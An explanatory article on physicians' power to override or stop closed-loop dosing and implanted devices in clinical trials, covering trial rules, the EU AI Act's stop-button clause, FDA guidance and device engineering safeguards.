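# Human override and stop capability for AI systems that control dosing or implanted devices in clinical trials

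## Closed-loop treatment and the physician's responsibility in a trial

Some medical devices measure something in the patient's body, compute a change in drug dose or electrical stimulation, and deliver it, sometimes every few minutes, without anyone approving each change. Before such a device reaches general use, researchers test it in clinical trials on patients who have a doctor responsible for their care. Human override and stop capability is that doctor's power to replace the device's dose with another or to end automatic control. It also includes the displays, switches and backup settings the doctor needs to use that power.

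### The loop at one bedside

Severe illness often raises blood glucose, and some intensive care patients need insulin through a drip to lower it. *Feasibility of fully automated closed-loop glucose control using continuous subcutaneous glucose measurements* reports a randomised trial in which a computer set the rate of that drip for up to 48 hours. Each patient in the automated group wore a glucose sensor under the skin of the abdomen or upper arm. A laptop ran the dosing algorithm, and two syringe pumps delivered the doses. Doctors and nurses continued to handle all other care, including feeding and any treatment of dangerously low or high glucose, under the unit's usual protocols.

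In each cycle of the loop, the sensor sends a reading to the *controller*, the algorithm that turns readings into a dose, and the controller compares it with a target. If the target is 7 millimoles per litre and the reading is 11, the difference, called the error, is 4. A very simple controller would raise the insulin rate in proportion to the error. The laptop in this trial ran a more elaborate method called model predictive control, which uses a mathematical model of how glucose responds to insulin to forecast the effect of different infusion rates. The software applies the rate whose forecast comes closest to the target and repeats the calculation as new readings arrive. The pump is the *actuator*, the part that delivers the treatment. Insulin enters the blood, glucose falls after a delay, the sensor measures the fall, and the controller uses the new reading in its next calculation.

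A closed-loop insulin system can go wrong because its sensor measures glucose in the tissue under the skin, while the doctors care about glucose in the blood. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), guidance for manufacturers from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), treats such indirect measurement as common. A device that gives oxygen to newborns, for instance, usually has to rely on a light sensor on the skin to estimate the oxygen in arterial blood. The patient's response can also change for reasons that have nothing to do with the drug. If a nurse pauses the tube feed so that the patient can go for a scan, glucose drops while the insulin of the past hour is still acting, and a forecast based on continued feeding is now wrong. Engineers call such an event a disturbance, and the FDA's list of disturbances includes meals,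 other treatments and changes in the patient's position.

Much hospital equipment regulates itself in a weaker sense, as when a ventilator holds the oxygen content of the air it delivers at the value the clinician has chosen. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* distinguishes this control of a machine variable from control of a patient variable, such as when a ventilator keeps changing the oxygen supply to hold the patient's blood oxygen steady. From here on, *closed-loop system* means a device of the second kind, which measures a body variable, computes a treatment change and delivers it without anyone approving each change.

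An *advisory system* may use the same readings and even the same algorithm, but it only recommends a dose, and the patient receives nothing until a physician accepts it. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* (Marks, van Rheede and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on devices that stimulate the brain and nerves, distinguishes a human *in* the loop, who makes every change to the therapy, from a human *on* the loop, who monitors a device that makes the changes. The paper's "manual loop" has no dosing algorithm, but an advisory system also has a human in the loop, since a person still decides each time. Even in an automated loop, a clinician chooses the target, the dose limits and the basic rules before the device takes over, so the physician exercises much of their control in advance.

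### Override, stop, fallback and withdrawal

After learning that the nurse has paused the patient's feed, the physician halves the insulin rate for the next hour. This is an *override*, a human decision that replaces the system's dose or setting while treatment continues.

Later she begins to distrust the sensor and switches off automatic control. This is a *stop*, which ends the computer's control of the drip but not necessarily the insulin. Someone now has to set the rate by hand, and to choose it well they need to know how much insulin the patient has already had.

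If a sensor comes loose, the device may act before a person does. It may enter a *fallback mode*, the state that a device enters by itself when it detects a fault and ends automatic control. In the FDA's example, a drug-delivery device with a disconnected sensor alerts the user and continues delivering the drug at a predetermined level. This is right for many treatments, though it may surprise people who expect an emergency stop to cut the power. The *safe state* is the condition of device and treatment that carries the least risk once automatic control has ended, and it depends on the drug and the patient. Delivering insulin at a fixed rate without a working sensor could drive glucose dangerously low, so pausing delivery and testing the patient's blood may be better. Pausing a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure could be fatal.

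*Withdrawal* concerns the person's place in the trial. The good clinical practice guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which many drug regulators apply, distinguishes it from stopping the treatment. Under it, participants should learn during the consent discussion that they may stop taking the product under test, or leave the trial, at any time and without penalty. A patient can come off the controller on the first night and remain a participant whom the researchers follow to the end. Conversely, in the insulin trial, the study ended for any patient who spent more than two hours outside the unit, whether or not anybody had doubts about the dosing. Researchers who record every stop as a withdrawal risk losing track of the patients for whom the controller did badly.

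### Who can halt what

ICH wrote its guideline for trials of medicines, and device trials have rules of their own, but the cast is much the same.

The *investigator* leads the trial at one hospital or clinic and is responsible for the participants there. The *treating physician* is the doctor responsible for a participant's medical care in the trial, and the ICH guideline requires this doctor to be an investigator or a sub-investigator. The investigator and the treating physician are often the same person. Nurses and other qualified staff may carry out the care, so the person who overrides or stops the system at night may well be a nurse acting under the physician's responsibility. These people can override or stop the system for one patient.

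Physicians in a trial also have to follow the protocol, the trial's written plan. ICH lets an investigator depart from it only when necessary to remove an immediate hazard to participants, and the investigator must then tell the sponsor promptly. In a closed-loop trial, a physician who merely doubts a dose would therefore have to decide whether it poses an immediate hazard before overriding it, unless the protocol lists override as a permitted action.

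An investigator can go further and suspend the site's part in the trial without the sponsor's agreement, provided that the sponsor, the ethics committee and the regulators receive a detailed explanation. The *sponsor* is the company or institution that starts and manages the trial, often the system's developer, and it can suspend or end the whole trial. The *ethics committee*, called an institutional review board in the United States, reviews the trial before it begins and periodically afterwards, and can suspend or terminate its approval.

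The *data monitoring board* reviews a trial's results as they accumulate. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Releases Guidance on Data Monitoring Committees for Clinical Trial Management* (2024), a law firm's summary, its members generally work independently of the trial team and see unblinded data, meaning they know who received which treatment. The board advises the sponsor to continue, change or end the trial, but the sponsor makes the final decision, according to National Law Review. Many trials have no such board, and the FDA requires one only for emergency research in which patients cannot consent beforehand.

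In practice, these powers differ in how quickly they can be used. An ethics committee normally decides at announced meetings with a quorum, and a monitoring board reviews data periodically. A pump can deliver a harmful dose within minutes, and only people near the patient or watching the patient's data can intervene in time.

### Why the treating physician keeps control

The case for giving the physician this power has four steps, and they do not all rest on the same kind of claim.

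Researchers run a trial because they do not yet know how the system behaves in real patients. Laboratory tests and simulations catch many faults in advance, but the FDA cautions that the errors people make with automated devices are not always predictable until somebody uses the device in a real clinic, operating room or home. Responses to a drug also vary between patients, and in the same patient from day to day.

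Someone who joins a trial consents to an experiment but also expects to remain a patient with a doctor. The ICH principles reflect this expectation by giving a qualified physician overall responsibility for trial-related medical care and by ranking the participant's safety and well-being above the interests of science and society. If the experiment required the physician to let a dose run that she believed to be harmful, she would no longer be acting as the participant's doctor.

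The physician also has information that the device lacks. Ordinary care often rests on a full assessment of the patient, while a controller may work from a single measured variable, and the FDA asks manufacturers to explain that difference. The paused feed is one example. A more worrying example is a patient who is bleeding internally while an automatic pump holds the blood pressure at its target by giving more and more drug. Under manual control, the falling pressure would normally set off an alarm, or a nurse would notice that she kept having to raise the dose. With the pump, the pressure looks fine and the deterioration can go unnoticed, a hazard that the FDA guidance describes in general terms. The physician's wider view helps only if she looks and the display shows the rising dose as well as the steady pressure.

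Marks and colleagues argue that moving from a manual to an automated loop does not reduce the clinical team's responsibility, though it may reduce how often the team intervenes. If they are right, a doctor who cannot change the dose is held responsible for harm she has no means of preventing. Either she should have the power to intervene or someone else should be responsible.

Good results can weaken some of these arguments. As trials accumulate, the risks become better known, and better sensors may narrow the gap between the device's information and the physician's. The arguments about consent and responsibility would hold even for an excellent controller, but they require only that the physician be able to step in, not that she do so often.

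The most serious objection to human override is that it may make a good controller worse. Closed-loop systems exist partly because people are bad at the work these systems do. *Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems*, a review of automated fluid therapy, argues that automation can take over tasks that demand constant attention but little judgement, leaving clinicians free to think about the patient's overall care. A clinician supervising such a system may step in when she shouldn't. For example, she may see glucose at 11 mmol/L and add insulin by hand, not realising that the pump delivered a large dose twenty minutes ago that has yet to take effect. When automatic control resumes, the controller may have no record of her extra dose unless somebody enters it. She may also step in too late, because she has stopped checking after weeks of uneventful operation. *A Lumped-Parameter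 Model of the Cardiovascular System Response*, a paper on testing automated fluid treatment, raises the concern that these devices give caregivers a false sense of security. The FDA's list of hazards includes both *automation bias* (the tendency to believe an automated system without checking it) and the gradual loss of skill in people who no longer make the decisions.

A little arithmetic shows what the disagreement turns on. Let *q* be the share of the controller's dosing decisions that are harmfully wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the supervisor corrects in time, and *H* the harm that each correction prevents. Let *f* be the share of sound decisions that she wrongly overrides, and *h* the harm that each of these mistakes causes. Override does more good than harm when

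*q* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *f* × *h*

In an invented example, the controller errs once in a thousand decisions, and the supervisor catches half of the errors but needlessly overrides one sound decision in a hundred. Her overrides then do more good than harm only if a caught error would have done more than about twenty times as much harm as a needless override does. That condition is easily met if the error is a potentially fatal overdose and the needless override causes an hour of slightly high glucose, but not if each would cause only a modest glucose excursion. As the controller improves, its error rate, *q*, falls, so a supervisor whose habits stay the same becomes more of a liability.

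Researchers can measure these quantities, at least roughly. Experiments that expose clinicians to deliberately unsafe advice give an estimate of *c*. Device logs record when people intervened, and researchers can replay each intervention in a computer model of the patient to estimate what dose the controller would have given, though the accuracy of that estimate depends on the model. The most direct evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients either to a controller that physicians may override freely or to the same controller with only an emergency stop, and compared their outcomes.

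Until such evidence exists for a particular system, the objection seems to justify less than it first appears to, because it is strong only if *q* is small, and in an early trial nobody knows *q*. It is a good reason to train supervisors, to show them how much drug is still acting, and perhaps to discourage small corrections. It is a much weaker reason to remove the stop, since removing it would not make a slow physician respond any faster.

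### How many such trials there are

Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, counted 8,532 AI-related trials on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov up to the end of April 2026. He placed 184 of them, about 2%, at the highest of four levels of autonomy, which covers semi-autonomous or closed-loop systems that can change a treatment without a person reviewing each decision. Of these trials, 125 involve glucose control, about 10 anaesthesia and sedation, roughly as many automatic oxygen and ventilation, about 8 neurostimulation and brain-computer interfaces, and about 6 blood-pressure and circulation control. One trial involves closed-loop antibiotic delivery.

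The figures are rough. Anthropic's Claude, a language model, decided which trials concerned AI, and doubtful cases went to Google's Gemini and then to manual review. Claude also assigned the autonomy levels from the registry's descriptions. The subtotals don't account for about 20 of the 184 trials. A stricter label in the same dataset identifies only 6 semi-autonomous trials. Rokach attributes the gap to inconsistent wording in the source data and considers 184 the more reliable number. That count includes only trials that the models classified as AI, so it may omit closed-loop trials that use conventional control software.

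Even so, the imbalance is clear, and it affects how much anyone can know about the risks. The median enrolment across all the AI trials was 193 people. If 193 patients use a device and none of them suffers a particular harm, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as about 1.5% (a standard rule of thumb divides three by the number of patients). Diabetes researchers can draw on more than two decades of closed-loop trials to reduce that uncertainty. For anaesthesia, Rokach found about ten trials. In one of them, a reinforcement learning algorithm (software that learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions) controls the dosing, and no anaesthesiologist is involved in the individual decisions.

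## What trial rules and the EU AI Act require

Whether the law requires a sponsor to build a stop control depends on what the trial is testing and where it takes place. The rules for drug and device trials do not mention a doctor switching off an algorithm. The European Union's AI Act mentions a stop button, but it applies mainly to products on the market.

### The physician clause in drug trials

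Under the ICH guideline, the treating physician is responsible for "trial-related medical care and decisions". Changing an insulin rate is a medical decision even when software makes it, so on a natural reading the physician is responsible for the controller's doses as well as her own. The guideline doesn't specify how she should change the controller's doses.

Under ICH guidance, a trial protocol should set out the rules for stopping treatment, and for adjusting or interrupting the dose, for one participant, part of the trial or the whole trial. ICH also recommends writing acceptable ranges into the protocol, so that ordinary variation does not count as a deviation. A closed-loop protocol could, for example, let the physician set any infusion rate between zero and a stated maximum for any clinical reason. An override within that range would then follow the protocol, even if the patient faced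 no immediate hazard.

The guideline has limited force for closed-loop systems, though, because it covers only medicines, vaccines and biological products. A trial that uses ordinary insulin to test an experimental controller is a device trial, so the guideline does not cover it. A trial of a new drug delivered by a new controller may have to satisfy both the guideline and the device rules. The guideline also mostly uses "should" and is binding only as far as national law gives it effect. In the United Kingdom, sponsors and investigators of medicines trials "must have regard to all relevant guidance". According to the government's compliance page, *Clinical trials for medicines*, they therefore cannot ignore the guideline's annexes, one of which contains the physician clause.

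### American device trials

The American rules are law and appear in *Part 812—Investigational Device Exemptions* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. An investigator must protect the rights, safety and welfare of the subjects in her care, follow the investigational plan, and allow the device to be used only on subjects under her supervision. Before the trial, she signs an agreement to supervise all testing of the device on people. Part 812 has no exact counterpart to the ICH clause, because it requires her to have suitable training and experience but not to be a physician.

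In an emergency, the investigator may depart from the plan at once to protect a subject's life or physical well-being. She must notify the sponsor and the ethics committee as soon as possible, and no later than five working days after the emergency. The sponsor must tell the FDA within five working days of learning of the departure. Outside an emergency, she needs the sponsor's prior approval. She also needs approval from the FDA and the ethics committee if the departure might affect the science or the subjects' rights, safety or welfare. An investigator who distrusts a glucose sensor while the subject is still well may not have an emergency yet. As in a drug trial, the best solution is a plan that already permits her to override and stop the system.

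A sponsor must immediately evaluate any *unanticipated adverse device effect*. The regulation defines this as a serious harm, life-threatening problem or death associated with the device, if the investigational plan did not already identify its nature, severity or frequency, or any other unanticipated serious problem with the device that bears on the subjects' rights, safety or welfare. If the sponsor determines that the effect presents an unreasonable risk, it must end all studies, or parts of studies, that present that risk. It must do so as soon as possible, within five working days of that determination and within fifteen of first hearing about the effect.

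Part 812 does not require a stop button, but the FDA can insist on one in a particular trial. A sponsor needs the agency's approval to test a *significant risk device*, meaning one with the potential for serious harm. This would include nearly every system that controls insulin, sedation or brain stimulation. The application must describe the added risks to subjects and how the sponsor will minimise them. The FDA may approve it with modifications, and investigators must comply with any conditions the agency attaches. The FDA's 2023 technical guidance indicates what its reviewers look for.

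### European device trials

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 governs device trials. Article 62 gives responsibility for participants' medical care to an appropriately qualified doctor or another person entitled to provide it under national law. It also requires an experimental device to meet the Regulation's general safety requirements, except in the respects the trial is examining, for which the sponsor must take every precaution to protect participants.

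Several of the general requirements apply to closed-loop systems. If a single fault occurs in the software or electronics, the design must eliminate the resulting risk or reduce it as far as possible. A device that delivers energy or substances must be able to prevent or signal dangerous errors in the amount delivered. A manufacturer could try to meet these requirements with a dose limit, an alarm and a fallback mode, and no stop control for the physician. But it would struggle to show that it had reduced the risk as far as possible, because those safeguards work only for faults that the designers foresaw, while a stop control also helps with faults they did not foresee.

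ISO 14155 is the international standard for good clinical practice in device trials, roughly equivalent to the ICH guideline for drug trials. It is voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract makes it binding. It requires the principal investigator to ensure that participants receive adequate medical care, and allows the investigator to depart from the plan in an emergency to protect them. Its sharpest difference from Part 812 is that the sponsor must suspend the trial on suspicion of an unacceptable risk, and end it if an assessment confirms the risk. Part 812's deadlines apply only after the sponsor has determined that the risk is unreasonable. Suspending on suspicion seems the better rule for a machine that doses people day and night, although it will interrupt some trials unnecessarily.

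### The stop button in the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk AI system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and stay alert to automation bias. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The procedure must bring the system to a halt in a safe state, so it need not cut the power. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves a supplier some room to argue about what a particular device needs.

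Hospitals must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026). On a ward at night, the nurse therefore needs both access to the stop button and permission to press it. Breaches of the duties for high-risk systems can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

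Most AI-driven closed-loop products would count as high-risk once on the market. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as decisions. A controller that learned its dosing policy from data almost certainly meets that definition, but one that applies a few fixed rules may not. Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* that medical AI is automatically high-risk if it is in class IIa, IIb or III under the Medical Device Regulation. The Regulation places closed-loop treatment systems in class III, the highest.

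Shojaei and colleagues also show how much Article 14 adds to existing device law. Using software that reads prostate scans as their example, they sorted the post-market duties in the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation into ten groups. Human oversight was one of only two groups found mainly in the AI Act. They found only a partial match for it in the Medical Device Regulation, in its clause on software reliability. This supports the view that European device law had no general override requirement before the AI Act.

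It is harder to tell whether Article 14 applies to a device that is still in a trial. Article 2 contains two exclusions for research. The first exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university's experimental controller that nobody intends to sell might qualify, but a company's trial in support of a marketing application would not. The second exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, but not testing in real-world conditions, which very likely includes trials on patients.

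Article 60 of the Act sets special rules for real-world testing. Participants must give informed consent, qualified people must oversee the test, and it must be possible for the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions to be "effectively reversed and disregarded". A dose is harder to reverse than a prediction because staff cannot remove insulin, for example, once it is in the blood. A closed-loop system could therefore meet this condition only loosely, by letting staff cancel the next dose and treat the effects of the last one.

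As enacted in 2024, however, Article 60 covers only the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education and law enforcement. Medical devices are classed as high-risk through the product laws listed in Annex I, and Article 60 leaves the existing rules on testing such products in place. As a result, neither the exemption for testing nor the regime that replaces it clearly covers an experimental closed-loop device.

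The most plausible reading is that the Medical Device Regulation alone governs the trial, and that Article 14 of the AI Act applies once the product goes on sale. A lawyer could argue that Article 14 already applies during the trial. The AI Act's duties apply to systems placed on the market or "put into service", which includes supplying a system to a user for its intended purpose. The Medical Device Regulation's definition of "put into service" expressly excludes investigational devices, but the AI Act's does not. On this argument, a company that supplies a controller to a trial hospital has put it into service and must give the physician a stop procedure.

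For now, the dispute has no practical effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a National Law Review article of July 2026, reports that the amending law known as the Omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Dennstädt and colleagues, writing shortly before the change, tell hospitals to prepare for August 2026, but the original deadline for most medical devices was August 2027.

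Proposed changes to the Act's scope may matter more than the dates. The European Commission's draft of the Omnibus, published in November 2025, would have opened Article 60 to products such as medical devices. Sponsors need to check whether the adopted text does the same, because Article 60's condition about reversing outputs could then apply to device trials. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of Annex I where Article 14 would no longer apply to them directly. If that proposal becomes law, any stop requirement for medical AI would have to come from device law.

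### Is an override legally required?

There is no general legal requirement for an override in clinical trials. Of the texts above, only Article 14 of the AI Act explicitly requires a stop control. It does not yet apply to medical devices, and when it does, it will probably not cover trials. Article 60 explicitly requires outputs to be reversible, but as enacted it does not cover medical devices. The ICH guideline, Part 812, the Medical Device Regulation and ISO 14155 make people responsible for participants' safety and let them decide how to protect it.

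Those duties still imply that a sponsor should build in a stop control, because an investigator with no means of changing a dose cannot comply with the law when a change is needed. The case is strongest for implants, since she cannot stop a stimulator under the skin without a programmer, a magnet or surgery. With an insulin drip, she can clamp the line or disconnect the pump, and a sponsor could argue that this was already a way to stop it. This provides no record of the last dose and no planned safe state, but it might satisfy a general duty of care.

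Whether a duty is explicit or implied affects what a sponsor has to prove. Under an explicit duty, an inspector can fail a device for having no stop control, even if nobody has been harmed. An implied duty more often matters after harm has occurred, when someone asks whether the precautions were reasonable. It also leaves open how fast a stop must work and who may use it. A company that hopes to sell its product in the EU after August 2028 has a commercial reason to settle these points early, because if it adds the stop control only after the trial, it will have no evidence from real patients that clinicians can use it.

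### What an ethics committee can demand

An ethics committee can make an implied duty explicit. Part 812 requires investigators to comply with any conditions the committee attaches to its approval. If the committee approves a trial on condition that the bedside nurse can stop the controller, that condition binds the investigator even though no statute mentions it.

*Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, by Eto, Miller and colleagues (2026), proposes a standard set of such conditions. It divides AI research into three stages. In stage 1, the system learns from existing data. In stage 2, people examine its outputs, which must not influence anyone's care. In stage 3, the outputs affect real decisions, and the committee should require four safeguards.

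First, participants and professionals must have clear, accessible ways to contest or override the system's outputs "without penalty". In a closed-loop trial, this would presumably rule out treating every override as a breach of protocol. Participants should also know, with limited exceptions, that AI is involved in decisions about them. A monitoring plan should specify what the team will measure, how often, who must act on the results, and which thresholds will trigger a change to the system, a suspension or the end of the study. Finally, a decommissioning plan should explain how the team will switch off, withdraw or safely retire the system when the study ends, pauses or stops early. For an implanted device, this plan may be the most important of these four measures, because the participant leaves the trial with the device still implanted.

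The proposal has no legal force, and the evidence for it is thin. The framework was presented at more than 28 institutions and conferences and revised in response to comments. The paper reports that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted it and that reviewers feel more confident. The paper does not show that the framework improves protection for participants, though it criticises an earlier set of review questions because their pilot study did not show this.

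The stages also fit closed-loop systems imperfectly. In stage 2, a controller can run silently beside ordinary care and record the doses it would have given, but physicians have no actual dose to override. Staff can practise on simulated patients, and the paper expects usability testing by the end of that stage, but the first stop while the system is treating a patient will still happen in stage 3. A committee could require a clinician at the bedside throughout for the first few participants, then relax that condition once the team has shown that the stop works.

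### From one patient's stop to a trial-wide halt

Suppose sixty intensive care patients in ten American and European hospitals are on an experimental insulin controller. On Monday afternoon, a physician notices that the controller is still raising one patient's insulin rate, although a blood test shows low and falling glucose. She stops automatic control, gives glucose and sets the insulin rate by hand. The patient recovers without harm. Judging by the device log, a recent software update seems to make the controller treat old sensor readings as new. All sixty patients are on the same version.

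The physician has the authority to stop the device for her own patient. If she is also the site's investigator, she can take the other participants at her hospital off the controller and suspend the site's part in the trial. All she can do for patients at the other nine hospitals is warn people, and formal warnings go through the sponsor. The main reporting deadlines are listed below, with the European limits in days taken from guidance by the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group.

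| Who reports | What | To whom | Latest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| US investigator | Unanticipated adverse device effect | Sponsor and ethics committee | 10 working days after learning of it |
| US sponsor | Results of its evaluation of the effect | FDA, all ethics committees and all investigators in the trial | 10 working days after first notice |
| EU investigator | Serious adverse event, or a device fault that could have caused one | Sponsor | 3 calendar days after site staff learn of it |
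| EU sponsor | The same, if other people face imminent serious harm and need prompt protection | Every member state where the trial is running | 2 calendar days after learning of it |
| EU sponsor | Other reportable events | Every member state where the trial is running | 7 calendar days after learning of it |
| EU sponsor | A halt or early end on safety grounds | Every member state where the trial is running | 24 hours |

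These limits are maximums, and most of the rules also require people to report as soon as possible or without delay. MedDeviceGuide, a trade guide, warns sponsors against applying the 7-day and 15-day limits of drug trials to devices. The eCFR's *§ 812.150 Reports* still included the investigator's 10-day limit in August 2026.

The American rules have a weak point in this example. Because the physician acted in time and nobody was hurt, the event is reportable only if it counts as an unanticipated serious problem. A software fault that could overdose sixty people is surely serious, but if the sponsor's risk analysis had already listed delayed sensor readings, with similar consequences and frequency, the sponsor could argue that the problem was anticipated. A thorough risk analysis would then make an urgent report less likely.

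Article 80 of the EU Medical Device Regulation closes this gap by covering any device deficiency that might have led to a serious adverse event if someone had not intervened or circumstances had been less fortunate. A successful stop is clearly such an intervention, whether or not anyone had predicted the fault.

Writing overrides into the protocol has a drawback here too. If the American plan had not permitted the stop, the physician would have had to report it to the sponsor and the ethics committee within five working days, as an emergency departure from the plan. Because the plan permits the stop, that duty does not apply. A protocol that allows overrides and stops should therefore set its own reporting deadline, which should be hours rather than days for a fault that other devices may share.

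The legal limits would otherwise allow five weeks to pass between the first stop and the last dose, if the investigator took the full ten working days to report an adverse effect and the sponsor took the full fifteen to end the study. A controller that recalculates every ten minutes would make about 5,000 dosing decisions at each bed in that time. The sponsor could take up to ten working days after first receiving notice to send its evaluation to the other investigators, who might hear nothing official before then.

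If the sponsor hesitates, the other investigators and the ethics committees can use their own powers to suspend the trial, though in a trial with ten committees, each may be able to stop it at only one hospital. The FDA can also withdraw its approval of an American study, without the usual prior hearing if continued testing would create an unreasonable risk to public health. An EU member state can suspend or end the trial on its own territory. It normally asks the sponsor or investigator for an opinion first, but it need not wait if the danger requires immediate action.

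Halting the trial does not by itself make the sixty patients safe. Part 812 defines termination as discontinuing an *investigation*, and the definition doesn't cover what should happen to a device that is treating someone at the time. If the sponsor disabled every controller remotely, patients could be left without insulin, or on a fixed rate that nobody had checked. ICH requires the investigator to ensure appropriate therapy and follow-up when a drug trial stops, and the same rule makes sense for devices. The sponsor should tell each site to move its patients to manual dosing with staff at the bedside, and send the recent dose history with the warning.

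Fixing the device is usually quicker than restarting the trial. Under Part 812, a sponsor may make a minor change to a device and notify the FDA within five working days, provided the change does not significantly alter the design or basic principles of operation. Correcting how the software handles the age of a reading might qualify. But if the sponsor has terminated the study and the device poses a significant risk, the study cannot resume without approval from both the FDA and the ethics committee. A sponsor might therefore prefer to call its action a pause, fix the software and carry on. ISO 14155 makes this harder because it requires the ethics committees, and regulators where national rules give them a role, to agree before a suspended trial resumes.

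## What developers must build: the FDA guidance of 2023 and IEC 60601-1-10

The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices and the international standard IEC 60601-1-10, *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), supply much of the engineering detail that the trial rules leave out. The guidance cites the standard at almost every step. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published the standard in 2007 and amended it in 2013 and 2020.

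"Must" is a little strong for either document. The guidance uses "should" for recommendations, and a manufacturer may satisfy the law in another way. The standard uses "shall", but the FDA treats such standards as voluntary. Part 820, an American regulation, is binding. It requires a manufacturer to verify its design (show that the device meets its specifications) and validate it (show that the specifications meet users' needs). A revised part 820 took effect on 2 February 2026 and incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard for device quality management. The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar, so the revision should change little in practice, although the guidance still cites the old clauses.

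An automatic blood-pressure infusion is a demanding test of these documents because its drugs act within minutes. Patients in shock often need norepinephrine, which raises the pressure, while patients with dangerously high pressure may receive clevidipine, which lowers it. In ordinary care, a nurse reads the monitor and resets the pump. Sriram, Abar and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure*, describe a controller that does this job. They tested it in computer simulations, on a bench rig and in anaesthetised pigs, but not yet in people. At each step it calculates

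dose rate = *K*₁ × (present error) + *K*₂ × (error accumulated so far) + *K*₃ × (rate at which the error is changing)

where the constants set the weight of each term. The first term is the simple proportional response described earlier. The second keeps raising the dose if the patient responds weakly, and the third slows the dosing as the pressure approaches the target. The second term is useful in a patient who needs a lot of drug, and dangerous when the reading is wrong, because a false error that never shrinks will push the dose up indefinitely.

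### Starting the controller and limiting the dose

Automatic control should not begin until the device has certain information about the patient, the equipment and the setting. The FDA calls this information the *entrance criteria*. For a norepinephrine controller, it might include the target pressure, the concentration of drug in the syringe and any doses staff have already given by hand. If somebody loads a double-strength syringe and the software calculates doses for the usual concentration, every dose will be twice the intended amount.

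The guidance defines *exit criteria* as the information the device gives the user as automatic mode ends, such as the patient's state and the amount of drug delivered, not as the conditions for leaving that mode. A nurse who takes over without this information has to guess a starting rate. Manufacturers should test whether users understand how the device enters and leaves each mode, and what they need to do in the meantime. A sensible extra test is to omit one required entry and confirm that the device does not start.

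Once the controller is running, dose limits reduce the harm from errors that nobody has noticed yet. An upper limit on the infusion rate restricts the damage from a false reading, and a lower limit prevents a harmful withdrawal of treatment. The FDA's example of a lower limit is that a machine supplying oxygen and anaesthetic gas should deliver at least 21% oxygen, roughly the share in ordinary air. A limit on the cumulative dose should count drug that the body has not yet responded to, because otherwise the controller can keep adding doses while earlier ones are still taking effect. A limit on how fast the dose can change prevents sudden jumps and reduces the swings that occur when a controller repeatedly overcorrects.

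To test these limits, a manufacturer can run the device at its worst-case delivery rates and with every combination of adjustable settings. The pump also needs testing over periods no longer than the controller's update interval, because a pump that delivers the right total over an hour may still be far off within a single interval. On the bench rig in Sriram et al., the monitor sent a reading every five seconds and the pump adjusted each time.

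Speed also matters when software copies a rule from ordinary care. Suppose a study shows that nurses can safely raise an infusion by one step an hour while the pressure is low. A controller that applied the same rule every five seconds could raise it by 720 steps in an hour. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to identify any difference between how a study applied a rule and how the software applies it.

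A patient who is getting sicker may need more drug than the dose limit allows, and will be undertreated if the device stays at the limit without alerting anyone. The device should therefore warn the user as it approaches a limit, or when the pump has run at its maximum for longer than expected without bringing the pressure to the target.

### Detecting faults

A controller calculates doses from whatever readings it receives, so the device needs ways to recognise bad ones. A lost signal is easy to detect, but noise from a patient's movement is harder. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider both whether the sensor flags poor or missing data and how the algorithm responds to it. The pump can also deliver a different amount from the one the controller set, and the connection between them can fail. In the earlier example of sixty patients on a faulty insulin controller, the software treated old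 sensor readings as new, which a check on the age of each reading would have caught.

Plausible but wrong readings are more dangerous. An arterial line measures blood pressure through a fluid-filled tube. If its pressure sensor slips about 14 centimetres below heart level, the weight of the fluid adds about 10 mmHg to the reading, and nothing on the screen looks unusual. A norepinephrine controller would then give too little drug. An independent measurement, such as one from an arm cuff, can reveal the error.

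The guidance warns that a sensor accurate enough for use on its own may not be accurate enough to control a pump. It also recommends that developers look up recalls and incident reports for any marketed component they use. They should then introduce noise, missing signals and pump failures into the complete system and show that it responds as intended.

### Fallback and manual takeover

A single blood-pressure pump may need two fallback modes, depending on the drug. Holding a fixed rate is usually better than stopping for norepinephrine, but a pause is often the smaller risk for clevidipine because continuing the infusion could lower blood pressure too much.

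A fixed rate also depends on the accuracy of the readings that produced it. If a sensor gave false readings for three minutes before the device detected the fault, the most recent rate is already wrong. A safer design would return to a rate from before the readings became suspect, or to one the physician chose in advance.

Some devices have a simpler protection called an interlock, which stops an infusion when a measurement crosses a threshold, such as stopping an opioid drip when the patient's blood oxygen falls too low. The 2020 amendment to IEC 60601-1-10 excludes such an interlock from the standard because it does not control the oxygen level. If the equipment also restarts the infusion automatically when the oxygen recovers, it counts as a closed-loop system and the standard applies. A developer who adds a separate interlock as a final safeguard therefore cannot rely on 60601-1-10 to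 specify how to develop it.

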